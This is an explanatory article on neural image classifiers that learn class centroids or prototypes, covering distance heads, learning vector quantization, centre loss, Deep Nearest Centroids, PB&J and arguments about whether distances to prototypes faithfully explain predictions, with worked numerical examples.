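# Learning class centroids and prototypes together with a neural classifier, and using distances to them as explanations

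## Classifiers, embeddings and distances to a class centroid

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or two hundred species of bird. A neural classifier does this through many layers of arithmetic whose parameters are learned from labelled examples. It outputs a class and a probability, but no reason for them. One way to supply a reason is to store one or more representative vectors for each class and measure how close each new input lies to them. The explanation might then be that a digit counts as a 3 because it lies near a stored vector for 3. Researchers have built such classifiers in several ways, mostly for images. They disagree about whether the network's decision should depend on the stored vectors, and about whether closeness explains anything.

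### The encoder and the softmax head

*Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (Wang, Han et al., 2022) describes the standard classifier as two functions applied in sequence. The first, the encoder, contains nearly all the layers. It turns the input into a list of numbers called the embedding, z, and the space of all possible embeddings is the embedding space. The embedding is usually much shorter than the input. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu et al., 2017) compresses handwritten digits of 784 pixels into 40 numbers, and ResNet34, a common image network with 34 layers, produces 512. Training determines what each number represents, without anyone choosing it in advance. The encoder stays opaque in all the methods that use centroids or prototypes.

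The second function is the softmax head. For each class it holds a weight vector w and a single number b, the bias, and it scores the class by the weighted sum w·z + b. The softmax then turns the scores s into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(class k) = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the encoder and the head together to raise the probability of the correct label. The resulting weight vector for a class such as "cardinal" has as many entries as an embedding, but it need not resemble the embedding of any cardinal.

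### Centroids, prototypes and the distance head

A class centroid is the mean of the embeddings of a class's training examples. It is a sensible single representative because no other point has a smaller total squared distance to those embeddings. It is less suitable when a class has distinct varieties, such as birds in flight and birds on a branch, because the mean may fall between them, where there are no examples. The usual remedy is to cluster the embeddings within the class and keep the mean of each cluster, called a sub-centroid.

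"Prototype" is a broader term than "centroid", and Li and colleagues say it is overloaded. They reserve it for a vector very close or identical to an encoded training example, whereas in few-shot learning, where a classifier has to learn a new class from a handful of examples, a prototype is a mean that need not correspond to any natural-looking image. A broad definition is more useful for comparing methods. Under it, a prototype is any stored vector that represents a class or part of one, whether it is a centroid, a vector adjusted freely during training, or the embedding of a real example. These differences matter when someone wants to look at a prototype, because an average of embeddings doesn't come with a picture the way a real example does.

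With one centroid per class, the simplest classifier is the nearest-centroid rule: assign the input to the class whose centroid lies closest to its embedding. To get probabilities as well, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, use the negative squared distance to each centroid as that class's score and apply the softmax:

p(class k) = exp(−‖z − c_k‖²) / Σ_j exp(−‖z − c_j‖²)

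A last layer of this kind, which computes class scores only from distances between the embedding and the prototypes, is a distance head.

Suppose the embedding space has two dimensions. Class A has its centroid at (0, 0), class B has its centroid at (4, 0), and the encoder places an input at (1, 1). The squared distance to A is 1² + 1² = 2, and the squared distance to B is 3² + 1² = 10. The nearest-centroid rule assigns the input to A. The softmax gives A a probability of e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻¹⁰), which is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁸), or about 0.9997.

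That probability deserves some suspicion, because it reflects the scale of the embedding space as well as the input's position in it. *Distance-Based Image Classification*, by Mensink, Verbeek and colleagues, puts a factor of one half in front of the squared distance, which gives 0.982 for the same input in the same place. An encoder can also raise the probability just by spreading its embeddings out. Doubling every coordinate in the example increases the squared distances to 8 and 40.

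Other distance heads combine the distances to several prototypes. Li and colleagues pass the distances to all prototypes through a learned weight matrix, so a prototype of one class can contribute to the score of another. With one prototype per class and the matrix fixed at minus the identity, their network reduces to the nearest-prototype rule. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes the common pattern as computing a similarity between the embedding and each learned prototype, often as a logarithmic function of distance, and then adding up the similarities in some transparent way.

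### With one centroid per class, the distance head is linear

A distance head looks like a different kind of machine from a softmax head. In the simplest case it isn't. Multiplying out the squared distance gives ‖z − c‖² = ‖z‖² − 2c·z + ‖c‖², and therefore

−‖z − c‖² = 2c·z − ‖c‖² − ‖z‖²

The last term depends only on the input, so it is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms, 2c·z − ‖c‖², have the form w·z + b, with w = 2c and b = −‖c‖². Snell and colleagues note that their own method, with squared Euclidean distance and one centroid per class, is therefore a linear classifier whose weights and biases are determined by the centroids. They suggest that it still works well because the encoder can learn all the non-linearity the task needs.

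In the example, A gets w = (0, 0) and b = 0, and B gets w = (8, 0) and b = −16. The input (1, 1) scores 0 for A and 8 − 16 = −8 for B, a gap of 8, as before. The two scores are equal when the first coordinate is 2, so the boundary between the classes is the vertical line halfway between the centroids. The second coordinate has no effect on the scores. Moving the input from (1, 1) to (1, 50) increases the squared distances to 2,501 and 2,509, but the gap is still 8 and A still gets a probability of 0.9997. The probability reflects how much nearer the input is to A than to B, but doesn't show whether it is near either centroid.

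Mensink and colleagues had worked out the same linear form before Snell's group, for a classifier that compares images with class means. They also considered letting the weights and biases vary freely, which gives ordinary multi-class logistic regression, the function a softmax head computes from its embeddings. When the class means determine the weights and biases, one can add a class by averaging its examples and storing the mean, without retraining. They tested the restriction on the biases alone, on a benchmark of 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After training with a free bias for each class, they replaced those biases with the ones computed from the class means, and the error went from 39.2% to 39.0%. Restricting the biases did not increase the error in this test, but the image features were fixed and hand-designed, not the output of a neural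 encoder.

Linearity also means that, with two classes, any softmax head that gives them different weights is equivalent to a distance head for some pair of points. The points can be placed with the head's boundary midway between them, at the separation that reproduces its probabilities. We therefore learn little about the head from being able to describe a decision as "closer to this point than to that one". A distance head also requires the points to be the class averages, or to meet whatever other condition the designer has set for a prototype.

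Snell and colleagues show that using the rule also amounts to assuming that each class forms a round Gaussian cloud in the embedding space, with all the clouds the same size and all the classes equally common. If one class is tightly bunched and another is widely spread, an outlying member of the wide class can easily lie nearer to the wrong centroid. A designer then has to either rely on the encoder to arrange the embeddings suitably or store more than one centroid per class.

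With more than one centroid per class, the classifier is no longer linear. If A gains a second sub-centroid at (8, 0) and B stays at (4, 0), the classifier assigns everything to the left of 2 and to the right of 6 to A, and the strip between to B. No single pair of linear scores can produce that division. Wang and colleagues represent each class by whichever of its sub-centroids is nearest to the input. Mensink and colleagues instead add up the contributions of all of a class's centroids, and they note that the number of centroids can be adjusted. One per class gives the class-mean classifier, and one per training image gives a weighted version of nearest-neighbour classification, in which every stored example contributes according to its distance.

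### Older forms of the idea

Comparing an input with stored representatives is much older than the neural versions. The class-mean rule dates from the early days of pattern recognition, and Mensink and colleagues made it competitive at scale. They kept the image features fixed and learned only a linear projection of them, aiming to bring each image nearer to the mean of its own class than to any other mean. Trained on 1.2 million images, this classifier performed about as well as the linear support vector machines that were then standard, and better than nearest-neighbour classification, which has to keep all the images. In Teuvo Kohonen's learning vector quantization (LVQ), training adjusts the stored vectors themselves. The software manual *LVQ_PAK* (Kohonen, Kangas and colleagues, 1992) describes several "codebook vectors" per class, with the nearest one deciding the class of an input.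 Training moves the nearest vector towards an input of its own class and away from an input of another. The manual states that the purpose is to define the borders between classes, not to model how the examples of a class are distributed, so a codebook vector can be well placed for classifying and still be a poor example of its class. It also warns against using raw pixels or sound waves as input without first extracting better features, which the encoder now does.

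Unlike both of these lines of work, *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification* (Bien and Tibshirani, 2011) aimed mainly to produce prototypes that people could interpret. Its prototypes are actual training examples. Each candidate covers the examples within a fixed radius of it, and the method looks for a small set that covers as many examples of the right class and as few of the wrong ones as it can. Bien and Tibshirani tested it on 7,291 handwritten digits from US postal codes. At the setting with the lowest test error, it kept only seven of the 1,005 images of the digit 1 but 493 of the 1,194 images of the digit 0, because people write zeros in more ways. Class averages were blurrier and less varied than the selected examples. They argued that letting prototypes sit anywhere may lower the error but makes them harder to interpret. Their example was data made up of words, where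 a blend of hundreds of words tells a reader very little.

Their most accurate classifier used too many prototypes for a person to read as an explanation. It misclassified 2.49% of the test digits, against 3.09% for nearest-neighbour classification using every training example, but it needed 3,372 prototypes, 2,914 of which covered no training example except themselves. The first 88, which they printed as a summary of the data, are closer to what an explanation could use. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) still presents their formulation as the classical way to choose examples that justify a prediction.

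### Where the centroids enter a neural classifier

These older methods took the features as given and learned at most a linear projection of them. A neural encoder can rearrange the whole feature space, which raises the question of how the centroids relate to the prediction.

A classifier may compute its prediction from distances to prototypes. In the networks of Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, a distance head replaces the softmax head, so the networks cannot classify without the prototypes. Training also shapes the encoder through these distances.

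A designer can instead keep the softmax head and use the centroids only in training, usually through an extra penalty that pulls each embedding towards the centroid of its class. These auxiliary centroids influence where the embeddings end up, but the trained network computes its answer from w·z + b, so the nearest auxiliary centroid may not belong to the predicted class. In the two-class example, if a softmax head had put its boundary at 0.5 instead of 2, the network would assign the input (1, 1) to B even though A's centroid is closer.

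Centroids can also be computed after training, from the embeddings of a finished network. If the softmax head still makes the predictions, distances to the centroids are a post-hoc explanation, and the same mismatch can occur. If the centroids replace the head, the result is a new classifier. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2023) describes one such classifier, KMEx (K-Means Explainer), which clusters each class's embeddings and assigns each input to the class of the nearest cluster mean. KMEx keeps the original encoder, but its prototypes were not part of the original model, and its predictions can differ from that model's.

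People prefer different arrangements largely because they disagree about what an explanation has to do. Li's and Wang's groups hold the built-in view, that the prototypes should be trained along with the network and that the network should base its decisions on them. On the after-training view, developers should train the network as usual and compute its prototypes afterwards. Sceptics hold that a distance in embedding space does not by itself explain a decision to a person, however the prototypes were obtained, because the encoder that produced the distance is still opaque.

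## How centroids are learned during training

Training processes the data in batches, often of a few hundred images or fewer. For each batch, the computer calculates a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are wrong, and adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers it, a procedure called gradient descent. Each adjustment to the encoder changes all the embeddings, so the class means computed before it are out of date. Keeping the means exact on ImageNet would require passing 1.2 million images through the encoder after every batch, which is far too slow. The methods differ mainly in what they do instead.

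### Collapse

If the loss were only the squared distance between each embedding and the centroid of its class, training could bring it to zero by moving all the embeddings and centroids to a single point. Every image would then be equally close to every class, so the classifier would be useless. This failure is called collapse. In *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016) warn that their own loss, which has this form, shrinks the embeddings and centroids to zero if nothing else supervises the network.

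The usual protection against complete collapse is a classification loss, most often −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. If all the centroids coincide, a distance head gives each of C classes a probability of 1/C, so the loss is log C for every input, or 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. Separating the classes lowers the loss.

It does less to prevent partial collapse. When a class has four sub-centroids, they can merge into one without making the class any harder to recognise. The embeddings can also stay apart but line up along a few directions, leaving most of the embedding space unused. Conversely, a rule that separates classes by pushing prototypes away from the wrong inputs may keep pushing them until they are far from the data.

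### Prototypes as free parameters

A known fault of LVQ2.1, a version of Kohonen's learning vector quantization, is that its prototypes drift apart without limit over many inputs. For an input x near the boundary between two classes, LVQ2.1 moves the nearest prototype of the correct class towards x and the nearest prototype of a wrong class away from it. Each moves by the same fraction of its own distance from x. The wrong-class prototype is normally farther from x, so it moves away by more than the correct-class prototype moves closer.

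Sato and Yamada, in *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization*, derived a rule without this fault. Call the squared distance from x to the nearest correct prototype d₁, and the squared distance to the nearest wrong one d₂. Their cost for each input is an increasing function f of the relative distance

μ = (d₁ − d₂) / (d₁ + d₂)

which lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the input is classified correctly. Gradient descent on this cost moves the correct prototype w₁ and the wrong prototype w₂ as follows, where α is a small step size and f′ is the slope of f:

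w₁ ← w₁ + α f′(μ) · d₂/(d₁ + d₂)² · (x − w₁)

w₂ ← w₂ − α f′(μ) · d₁/(d₁ + d₂)² · (x − w₂)

Each prototype's step is multiplied by the other prototype's distance, so the nearer prototype gets the larger factor. In the earlier two-class example, A's prototype is at (0, 0), B's is at (4, 0) and an input of class A is at (1, 1), so d₁ is 2, d₂ is 10 and μ is −0.67. Leaving out the common factor α f′(μ), A's prototype moves 0.098 towards the input and B's moves 0.044 away. If each prototype instead moved by the same fraction of its distance from the input, B's would move 2.2 times as far as A's.

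Sato and Yamada checked this on artificial data with one prototype per class, by varying how strongly the opposite distance scales each step. When attraction outweighed repulsion, the gap between the two prototypes stayed constant; otherwise it kept growing. They also chose f so that its slope peaks at μ = 0 and the peak narrows during training, which gradually restricts learning to inputs near the boundary. On printed Chinese characters from 500 classes, the new rule had an error rate of 0.05%, against 0.11% for LVQ2.1 and 0.23% for class means. The test set had 6,500 characters, so these rates mean about 3, 7 and 15 mistakes. The result fits the argument about divergence, but with so few mistakes it is weaker evidence than the argument itself.

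Classical prototypes were vectors of fixed, hand-designed features. *Learning vector quantization for (dis-)similarities* points out that these prototypes lie in the same space as the data, so an expert can inspect them in the same way. Prototypes in the feature space of a neural encoder can't be inspected this directly.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning*, trained the encoder and the prototypes together by gradient descent. They removed the softmax head, gave each class one or more freely adjustable prototypes, and assigned each image to the class of the nearest one. They tried four classification losses, three of which compare only d₁ and d₂. One of these is a margin loss, max(0, d₁ − d₂ + m), which falls to zero once the correct prototype is closer by at least m. Choosing m is difficult because the size of the distances is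 not known in advance. The encoder can also meet any fixed margin just by spreading its embeddings out. Dividing d₁ − d₂ by d₁ + d₂, as Sato and Yamada did, solves both problems, because the ratio does not change when all the distances grow by the same factor.

The remaining loss, distance-based cross-entropy, multiplies the negative squared distances to all the prototypes by an adjustable constant and applies a softmax. The loss is −log of the total probability assigned to the correct class's prototypes. With one prototype per class and the constant set to 1, this is the distance head of Snell and colleagues. Distance-based cross-entropy adjusts all the prototypes at every step, while the margin losses adjust only two, and Yang and colleagues report that it converges faster.

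None of these losses makes an embedding end up near its prototype. The gradient of the margin loss with respect to the embedding is twice the vector from the correct prototype to the wrong one, wherever the embedding is. In the two-class example, training pushes an embedding of class A left, away from B, but never up or down, so the input at (1, 50) stays far from its prototype. The network could classify perfectly with prototypes that are far from every image they are meant to represent, which would make them poor explanations.

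Yang and colleagues therefore added a second term, the prototype loss, which is the squared distance from the embedding to the nearest prototype of its own class. The total is

loss = classification loss + λ · ‖z − m‖²

where z is the embedding, m is that prototype and λ sets the strength of the pull. On its own the second term would cause collapse. Combined with the first, it draws each class into a compact cluster while the classification loss keeps the clusters apart. They trained a network with two-dimensional embeddings on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, so that they could plot the result. Without the prototype loss, the classes were separable but spread out. With it, they formed tight clusters, and a larger λ made them tighter. Test accuracy hardly moved: 99.28% without the extra term and between 99.29% and 99.33% with it, when repeated runs varied by about 0.1 points.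 Accuracy alone would not have revealed whether the prototypes were close to the data.

The learned prototypes are still not exactly class means. The prototype loss alone would place each one at the mean of the embeddings assigned to it, but the classification loss also acts on it, so its final position is a compromise that depends on λ.

In their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Yang and colleagues started every prototype at zero. This is the collapsed arrangement described above, but training escaped from it. With distance-based cross-entropy, the encoder gets no classification signal at the first step, because every class is equally far from every embedding. The prototypes still move, each towards embeddings of its own class and, more weakly, away from those of other classes. As long as the untrained encoder gives different classes slightly different average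 embeddings, the prototypes separate and the encoder starts to receive a signal. Across four network designs, the trained classifiers matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of a softmax head. For a much larger task, handwritten Chinese characters in 3,755 classes, the group instead started each prototype at the mean of its class. The four losses gave accuracies between 97.35% and 97.61%, against 97.55% for softmax, so the choice of loss made little difference there.

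The advantage looked much larger when training data were scarce. Using only 3% of the MNIST training images, the prototype network reached 94.9% accuracy and the softmax network 50.8%, though the softmax result varied widely between runs. However, both networks had to compress each digit into two numbers, an unusually severe restriction. A softmax head with more dimensions to work with might have done much better.

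### Auxiliary centroids beside a softmax head

Wen and colleagues kept the softmax head and added centroids to make embeddings within each class more similar. They were working on face recognition, where a system has to compare people who were never in the training data. A softmax head has no output for these people, so the system needs to give two photographs of the same person similar embeddings. The softmax loss only requires classes to be separable, and it leaves a lot of variation within each one.

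Their addition, centre loss, penalises that variation. With z_i for the embedding of image i and c for the centroid of its class, the total loss is

loss = softmax loss + (λ/2) · Σ_i ‖z_i − c‖²

The encoder learns from both terms. The weights of the softmax head learn only from the first. The centroids follow a separate rule, applied after each batch. For a class with n images in the batch,

Δc = Σ_i (c − z_i) / (1 + n), and then c ← c − α · Δc

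where the sum runs over those n images and α is a rate between 0 and 1.

Suppose a class has its centroid at (0, 0) and the batch contains two of its images, at (1, 1) and (3, 1). The differences c − z_i are (−1, −1) and (−3, −1). Their sum is (−4, −2), and dividing it by 1 + 2 gives (−1.33, −0.67). With α = 0.5, we subtract half of this from the old centroid to get (0.67, 0.33), which is a third of the way to the batch mean at (2, 1). With one image in the batch, the centroid would move a quarter of the way, and with many it would move nearly half. The extra 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when a class has no images in the batch, and the centroid then stays where it is. Wen and colleagues introduced α so that a few mislabelled images could not move a centroid far.

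When there are many classes, each batch updates only a small fraction of the centroids. The centre loss experiments used a training set of 17,189 people and batches of 256 images, so at least 98% of the centroids did not change at each step. Over 28,000 steps, each person's images appeared about 400 times on average. *Anchor-based Nearest Class Mean Loss for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) instead pulls embeddings towards an anchor for each class and does not update the anchors from batches. Anchors that start apart and never move cannot merge, but someone has to choose their positions.

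In centre loss, only the softmax term prevents collapse. If all the embeddings merged, the softmax head could not distinguish the classes and its loss would be high. The centroids stay apart only because the embeddings do. Face-matching accuracy was stable over a wide range of α and of λ, which sets the balance between the terms, and the values chosen were λ = 0.003 and α = 0.5. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark for judging whether two photographs show the same person, adding centre loss raised accuracy from 97.37% to 99.28%. The test compared pairs of embeddings directly, without the softmax head or the centroids. The result is good evidence that centre loss improves an embedding space, but the test was not meant to show that the centroids explain anything.

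Yang and colleagues object that a predefined rule updates these centroids, so the network does not really learn them. This objection seems weaker once you differentiate the loss.

The sum in Δc is the gradient of centre loss with respect to the centroid, so the update rule is gradient descent with an adjusted step size. The more important difference is that Yang's prototypes, unlike Wen's centroids, determine the prediction.

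Centre loss does not tie the softmax head's boundary to the midline between two centroids, so the nearest auxiliary centroid can belong to a class that the head did not choose. In the two-class example, call the two coordinates u and v, so that the midline is u = 2. Suppose the head scores B above A by 4(2u + v − 5). It classifies both centroids correctly. An input at (1, 4) is nearer to A, with squared distances of 17 to A and 25 to B, yet the head gives B a probability of 0.98. The two boundaries cross at (2, 1) and the regions of disagreement widen away from that point, so the head and the nearest centroid are most likely to disagree on unusual inputs.

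On labelled data, the rate at which the head and the nearest-centroid rule disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. If the head is wrong on 5% of inputs and the nearest-centroid rule on 6%, they disagree on between 1% and 11%. Compact, well-separated classes make both error rates small, and this is how centre loss helps. But the disagreements occur mostly among mistakes and borderline cases, where people are most likely to want an explanation.

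### Running averages

Wang and colleagues' network, Deep Nearest Centroids (DNC), has no freely adjustable prototypes. Gradient descent changes only the encoder, and the sub-centroids follow as averages of its embeddings. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues store four sub-centroids for each of the 1,000 classes. Each training step goes roughly as follows:

1. The encoder embeds the batch, and the distance head scores each class by its closest sub-centroid.
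2. The loss is −log of the probability of the correct class, and its gradient adjusts the encoder.
3. Within each class, a clustering procedure assigns the available embeddings to the four sub-centroids.
4. Each sub-centroid p moves slightly towards the mean x̄ of the embeddings assigned to it: p ← 0.999p + 0.001x̄.

The pseudo-code measures closeness with a dot product. For vectors scaled to length 1, this gives the same ranking as distance, because ‖z − p‖² = 2 − 2z·p.

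Step 3 keeps the sub-centroids from merging. If DNC assigned each embedding to its closest sub-centroid, one of the four might receive the whole class, and the other three would never be updated. DNC therefore requires the four to receive equal shares of the images. It finds such an assignment by Sinkhorn iteration, which starts with a table of similarities that has one row per sub-centroid and one column per image. The procedure divides each similarity by 0.05 and exponentiates the result. It then alternately rescales the rows, so that each sub-centroid gets the same total, and the columns, so that each image counts once. Wang and colleagues found three rounds sufficient.

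For example, four images might have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to one sub-centroid and 0.5 each to a second, so all four are closer to the first. After the rescaling converges, the first sub-centroid's shares of the images are 0.95, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05. The first two images stay with it, and the last two, which are least similar to it, go to the second.

Dividing each class equally among its sub-centroids is a strong assumption. If nine-tenths of a class's photographs show birds in flight and the rest show birds on branches, the procedure will not give the branch photographs a small cluster of their own. It also cannot recover variety that the encoder has removed. If all the embeddings of a class were identical, any equal division would produce four identical means. According to comments in the pseudo-code, the update uses only images that the network already classifies correctly.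 If so, the sub-centroids summarise only the easier members of a class.

The factor of 0.999 in step 4, called the momentum, makes each sub-centroid a running average. After 1,000 updates, the original value still has a weight of about 37%. With a lower momentum, the average follows the changing encoder more closely but varies more from batch to batch. Raising the momentum reduces this variation but gives more weight to embeddings from earlier versions of the encoder. With a 101-layer network on ImageNet, accuracy was 73.8% with no momentum, 77.8% at 0.999 and 77.3% at 0.9999.

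A batch of 256 images cannot include all 1,000 classes or their 4,000 sub-centroids. DNC therefore keeps a memory of embeddings from earlier batches and clusters them with the current ones. The largest memory held 1,000 batches, or 256,000 images, about 64 per sub-centroid. It added only 0.3 points of accuracy compared with no memory, much less than the momentum did.

Going from one sub-centroid per class to four raised accuracy on ImageNet by half a point. Four was the most the group's hardware allowed, so it is not necessarily the best number. Yang and colleagues had found no benefit from using two to five prototypes per class on CIFAR-10, and suggested that a good encoder can gather even a varied class into one cluster. The two findings are compatible if ImageNet's classes are harder to gather into single clusters, but neither effect is large.

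To represent each sub-centroid with a real image, Wang and colleagues trained a 50-layer version for 90 epochs, or passes through the training data, and then replaced each sub-centroid with the embedding of its closest training image, a step called projection. For the last ten epochs, the chosen images stayed fixed, and each sub-centroid changed only as the encoder's embedding of its image changed. This let the encoder adapt to the images that would later serve as explanations. The procedure lowered accuracy by about a tenth of a point.

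*Interpretable3D*, by Feng, Quan and colleagues, combines this approach with learning vector quantization (LVQ) for objects recorded as 3D point clouds. The prototypes start as randomly chosen training examples. At each step, a Sinkhorn procedure updates them as running averages. An LVQ rule then moves the prototype closest to an input towards it if the classification was correct and away from it otherwise. LVQ can produce "dead units", prototypes that are never the closest to any input and so never move. Starting the LVQ step from the running averages is meant to avoid this. The resulting prototypes are no longer plain averages, because the LVQ step shifts them to improve classification. In the last 20 epochs, *Interpretable3D* uses the embeddings of real examples as prototypes instead, so each prototype corresponds to a specific object that can be shown.

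### Class examples drawn afresh

Stored vectors go out of date as training changes the encoder that produced them. The prototypical networks of Snell and colleagues avoid this by storing no vectors during training. Each training step selects some classes, averages the embeddings of a few examples from each, and classifies other examples by their distances to those averages. The current encoder computes all of these embeddings, and the gradient passes through both the averages and the embeddings of the examples being classified.

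Sit, Keith and Bergen (2024), in *Improving Explainability of Softmax Classifiers Using a Prototype-Based Joint Embedding Method*, go further and drop the average. Their method, PB&J, compares each training image with one randomly chosen example of every class. The same encoder embeds them all. If d is the distance between the image and the example of class i, the similarity is

m_i = log((d² + 1) / (d² + 10⁻¹⁰))

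A learned matrix W then combines the similarities into class scores, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Training minimises the negative log probability of the correct class. The small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero when the two embeddings coincide, and caps the similarity at about 23.

This similarity approaches zero as distance grows, unlike the negative squared distance. In the two-class example, with the class examples at (0, 0) and (4, 0), the input at (1, 1) has similarities of 0.405 and 0.095. For the input at (1, 50), both are about 0.0004. The squared-distance head gave both inputs the same probability of 0.9997. With W at the starting values Sit and colleagues use for MNIST, PB&J would give the distant input about 0.5 for each class.

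W starts with a large positive number γ on its diagonal and −γ/(C − 1) everywhere else, where γ is 100 for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Similarity to an example of class A therefore raises the score for A and lowers the scores for all other classes, so training tends to move images towards members of their own class. If every embedding merged into one point, all the similarities would be equal, the entries in each row of W would cancel, and every class would get a score of zero. The loss would then be log C, as in the other distance heads, so total collapse gives a high loss at the start. Training can change W, however, and W is not constrained to keep this pattern.

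Random selection also has an effect like that of centre loss, but doesn't use a centre. Any member of a class may be chosen as the example at the next step, so the loss stays low only if an image is closer to nearly all the other images in its class than to images in other classes. Embeddings can still partially collapse, using only some of the available dimensions. To address this, Sit and colleagues add a learned linear layer that maps the encoder's output to a shorter vector of 256 or 400 numbers. They take this from earlier work on networks that embed several images jointly.

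Embedding an example of every class for every image would take a lot of computation. PB&J instead uses examples from the same batch, which are already embedded, and draws extra images only for missing classes. Sit and colleagues report that training takes about as long as it does for a standard network. A batch can easily cover ten classes, but with 1,000 classes and batches of 256, at least 744 classes would be missing each time, and reusing embeddings would avoid little of the computation.

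After training, there are two ways to classify an image. The first is to draw 100 sets of class examples, make a prediction from each set, and take the most common answer. The proportion of sets that give that answer is the confidence, and a user can look at the examples behind any one prediction. For a photograph of a coat from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the predictions were split between "coat" and "shirt", depending on which coat and which shirt were drawn. The second is to make a single prediction, replacing the examples with class centroids computed once from the whole training set. The two methods had the same accuracy to one decimal place on three image benchmarks. They may still classify a particular image differently, because training never used those centroids and the similarity to an average is not the same as the average of the similarities.

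## The case for prototypes that carry the decision

Deep Nearest Centroids needs its sub-centroids to classify, but the network of Wen and colleagues predicts without using its centroids. People who hold the built-in view think a stored vector can explain a prediction if the model uses it to make that prediction, and not otherwise.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the most general argument for this view, focusing on decisions such as bail and medical diagnosis. A post-hoc explanation usually comes from a second, simpler model that approximates the first. Rudin argues that if the approximation were perfect, the simpler model could replace the original, so the approximation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the rest, and a user looking at one explanation can't tell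 whether it belongs to the 90%.

Matching the model's predictions isn't enough either. Rudin's example is a model that predicts from age and criminal history whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data she has studied, so a second model that imitates the first using race could reproduce most of its predictions. It would give race as the reason for a prediction, although the original model never used race. Rudin calls an explanation faithful if it reflects what the model computes, and this one does not. The nearest auxiliary centroid may also fail to reflect what the classifier computes, even when it belongs to the predicted class.

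Li and colleagues add that several conflicting explanations of one prediction can all be convincing, with none of them correct. Their example is activation maximisation, which searches for the image to which a network responds most strongly. The raw results are mostly grey, so researchers add a penalty that favours natural-looking pictures, and the result reflects the penalty as well as the network. Heat maps of the important regions of an image avoid this problem but leave out most of the reason for a prediction. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar objection to prototypes found after training. The training images that activate a finished network most strongly can be called prototypes, but the network does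 not use them to classify anything.

The alternative is to restrict the form of the model so that the explanation is one of the steps in its calculation. Rudin argues that this need not reduce accuracy. For a finite dataset, there are usually many models with almost the same accuracy, and she argues that if this group is large and varied, it probably contains an interpretable one. Her best evidence comes from tabular data with meaningful features. On data from a Florida county, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 inputs. For images, she cites her own group's prototype networks, which were roughly as accurate as the networks they were based on, though she admits they are harder to train. Her argument is a reason to look for an accurate interpretable model, but it doesn't guarantee that gradient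 descent will find one.

Her claim that explanations must be wrong is strongest against models that imitate other models. An explanation can also be true but incomplete, and a correctly computed distance to a centroid is a fact about the embedding whether or not the network used it. When the distance is built into the classifier, it is also part of the reason for the decision, though only part, because the encoder does most of the computation before the distance is measured. Li and colleagues say that their network lets a user "partially trace the path of classification".

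### A network that draws its own prototypes

Li and colleagues wanted people to be able to see the prototypes their network uses, so they gave it a decoder, a second set of layers that turns an embedding back into a picture. An encoder and decoder trained together form an autoencoder. The prototypes lie in the same space as the embeddings, so the decoder can turn them into pictures too. The network uses the distance head described earlier, with a learned weight matrix.

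Training minimises

loss = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

with all three constants set to 0.05. For n training images with embeddings z_i, and m prototypes p_j, the terms are:

- E is the usual classification loss, averaged over the images.
- R, the reconstruction loss, is the average squared difference between an image and the decoder's copy of it. It trains the decoder.
- R₁ = (1/m) Σ_j min_i ‖p_j − z_i‖² is the average squared distance from each prototype to its nearest embedding. It pulls every prototype towards some real example, so that the decoder receives vectors like those it has learned to draw.
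- R₂ = (1/n) Σ_i min_j ‖z_i − p_j‖² is the average squared distance from each embedding to its nearest prototype. It makes the prototypes spread out until every example has one nearby.

R also helps the classification loss prevent collapse, because the decoder could not reconstruct different images from identical embeddings. Computing R₁ exactly requires searching the whole training set for each prototype. To save time, Li and colleagues search only the current batch of 250 images.

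Li and colleagues tested R₁ and R₂ on computer-generated pictures of cars seen from eleven angles, where the task is to name the angle. Without R₁, the decoded prototypes did not look like real cars. Without R₂, some prototypes resembled one another, and together they did not represent all the data. Li and colleagues judged this by eye, but the results are what one would expect from the two formulas.

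On MNIST, a network with 15 prototypes reached 99.22% test accuracy after 1,500 epochs. Replacing the prototype layer with an ordinary layer of the same size gave 99.24%, and removing the decoder as well gave 99.23%. With 10,000 test images, these differences are one or two images. On the cars, the prototype network scored 93.5% and the version without prototypes 94.2%, a difference of one image in 154. On Fashion-MNIST, the prototype network reached 89.95%, within the range of 87.6% to 92.5% for standard networks of similar complexity. Prototypes reduced accuracy very little on these tasks, but the tasks are small and fairly easy.

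A reader can redo the whole calculation after the encoder for one handwritten 6, using the published weights and distances. The image lies at distances of 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41 from the three prototypes that look like a 6, and at 0.70 or more from the other twelve. The closest prototype has a weight of −11.20 for class 6, so it lowers that class's score by only 11.20 × 0.15, or 1.7. A prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for class 0, and its distance of 0.70 lowers the score for 0 by 18.0. Adding up all fifteen products gives a score of about 24.3 for class 6 and 10.2 for the runner-up, class 0. The softmax then gives class 6 a probability above 99.99%.

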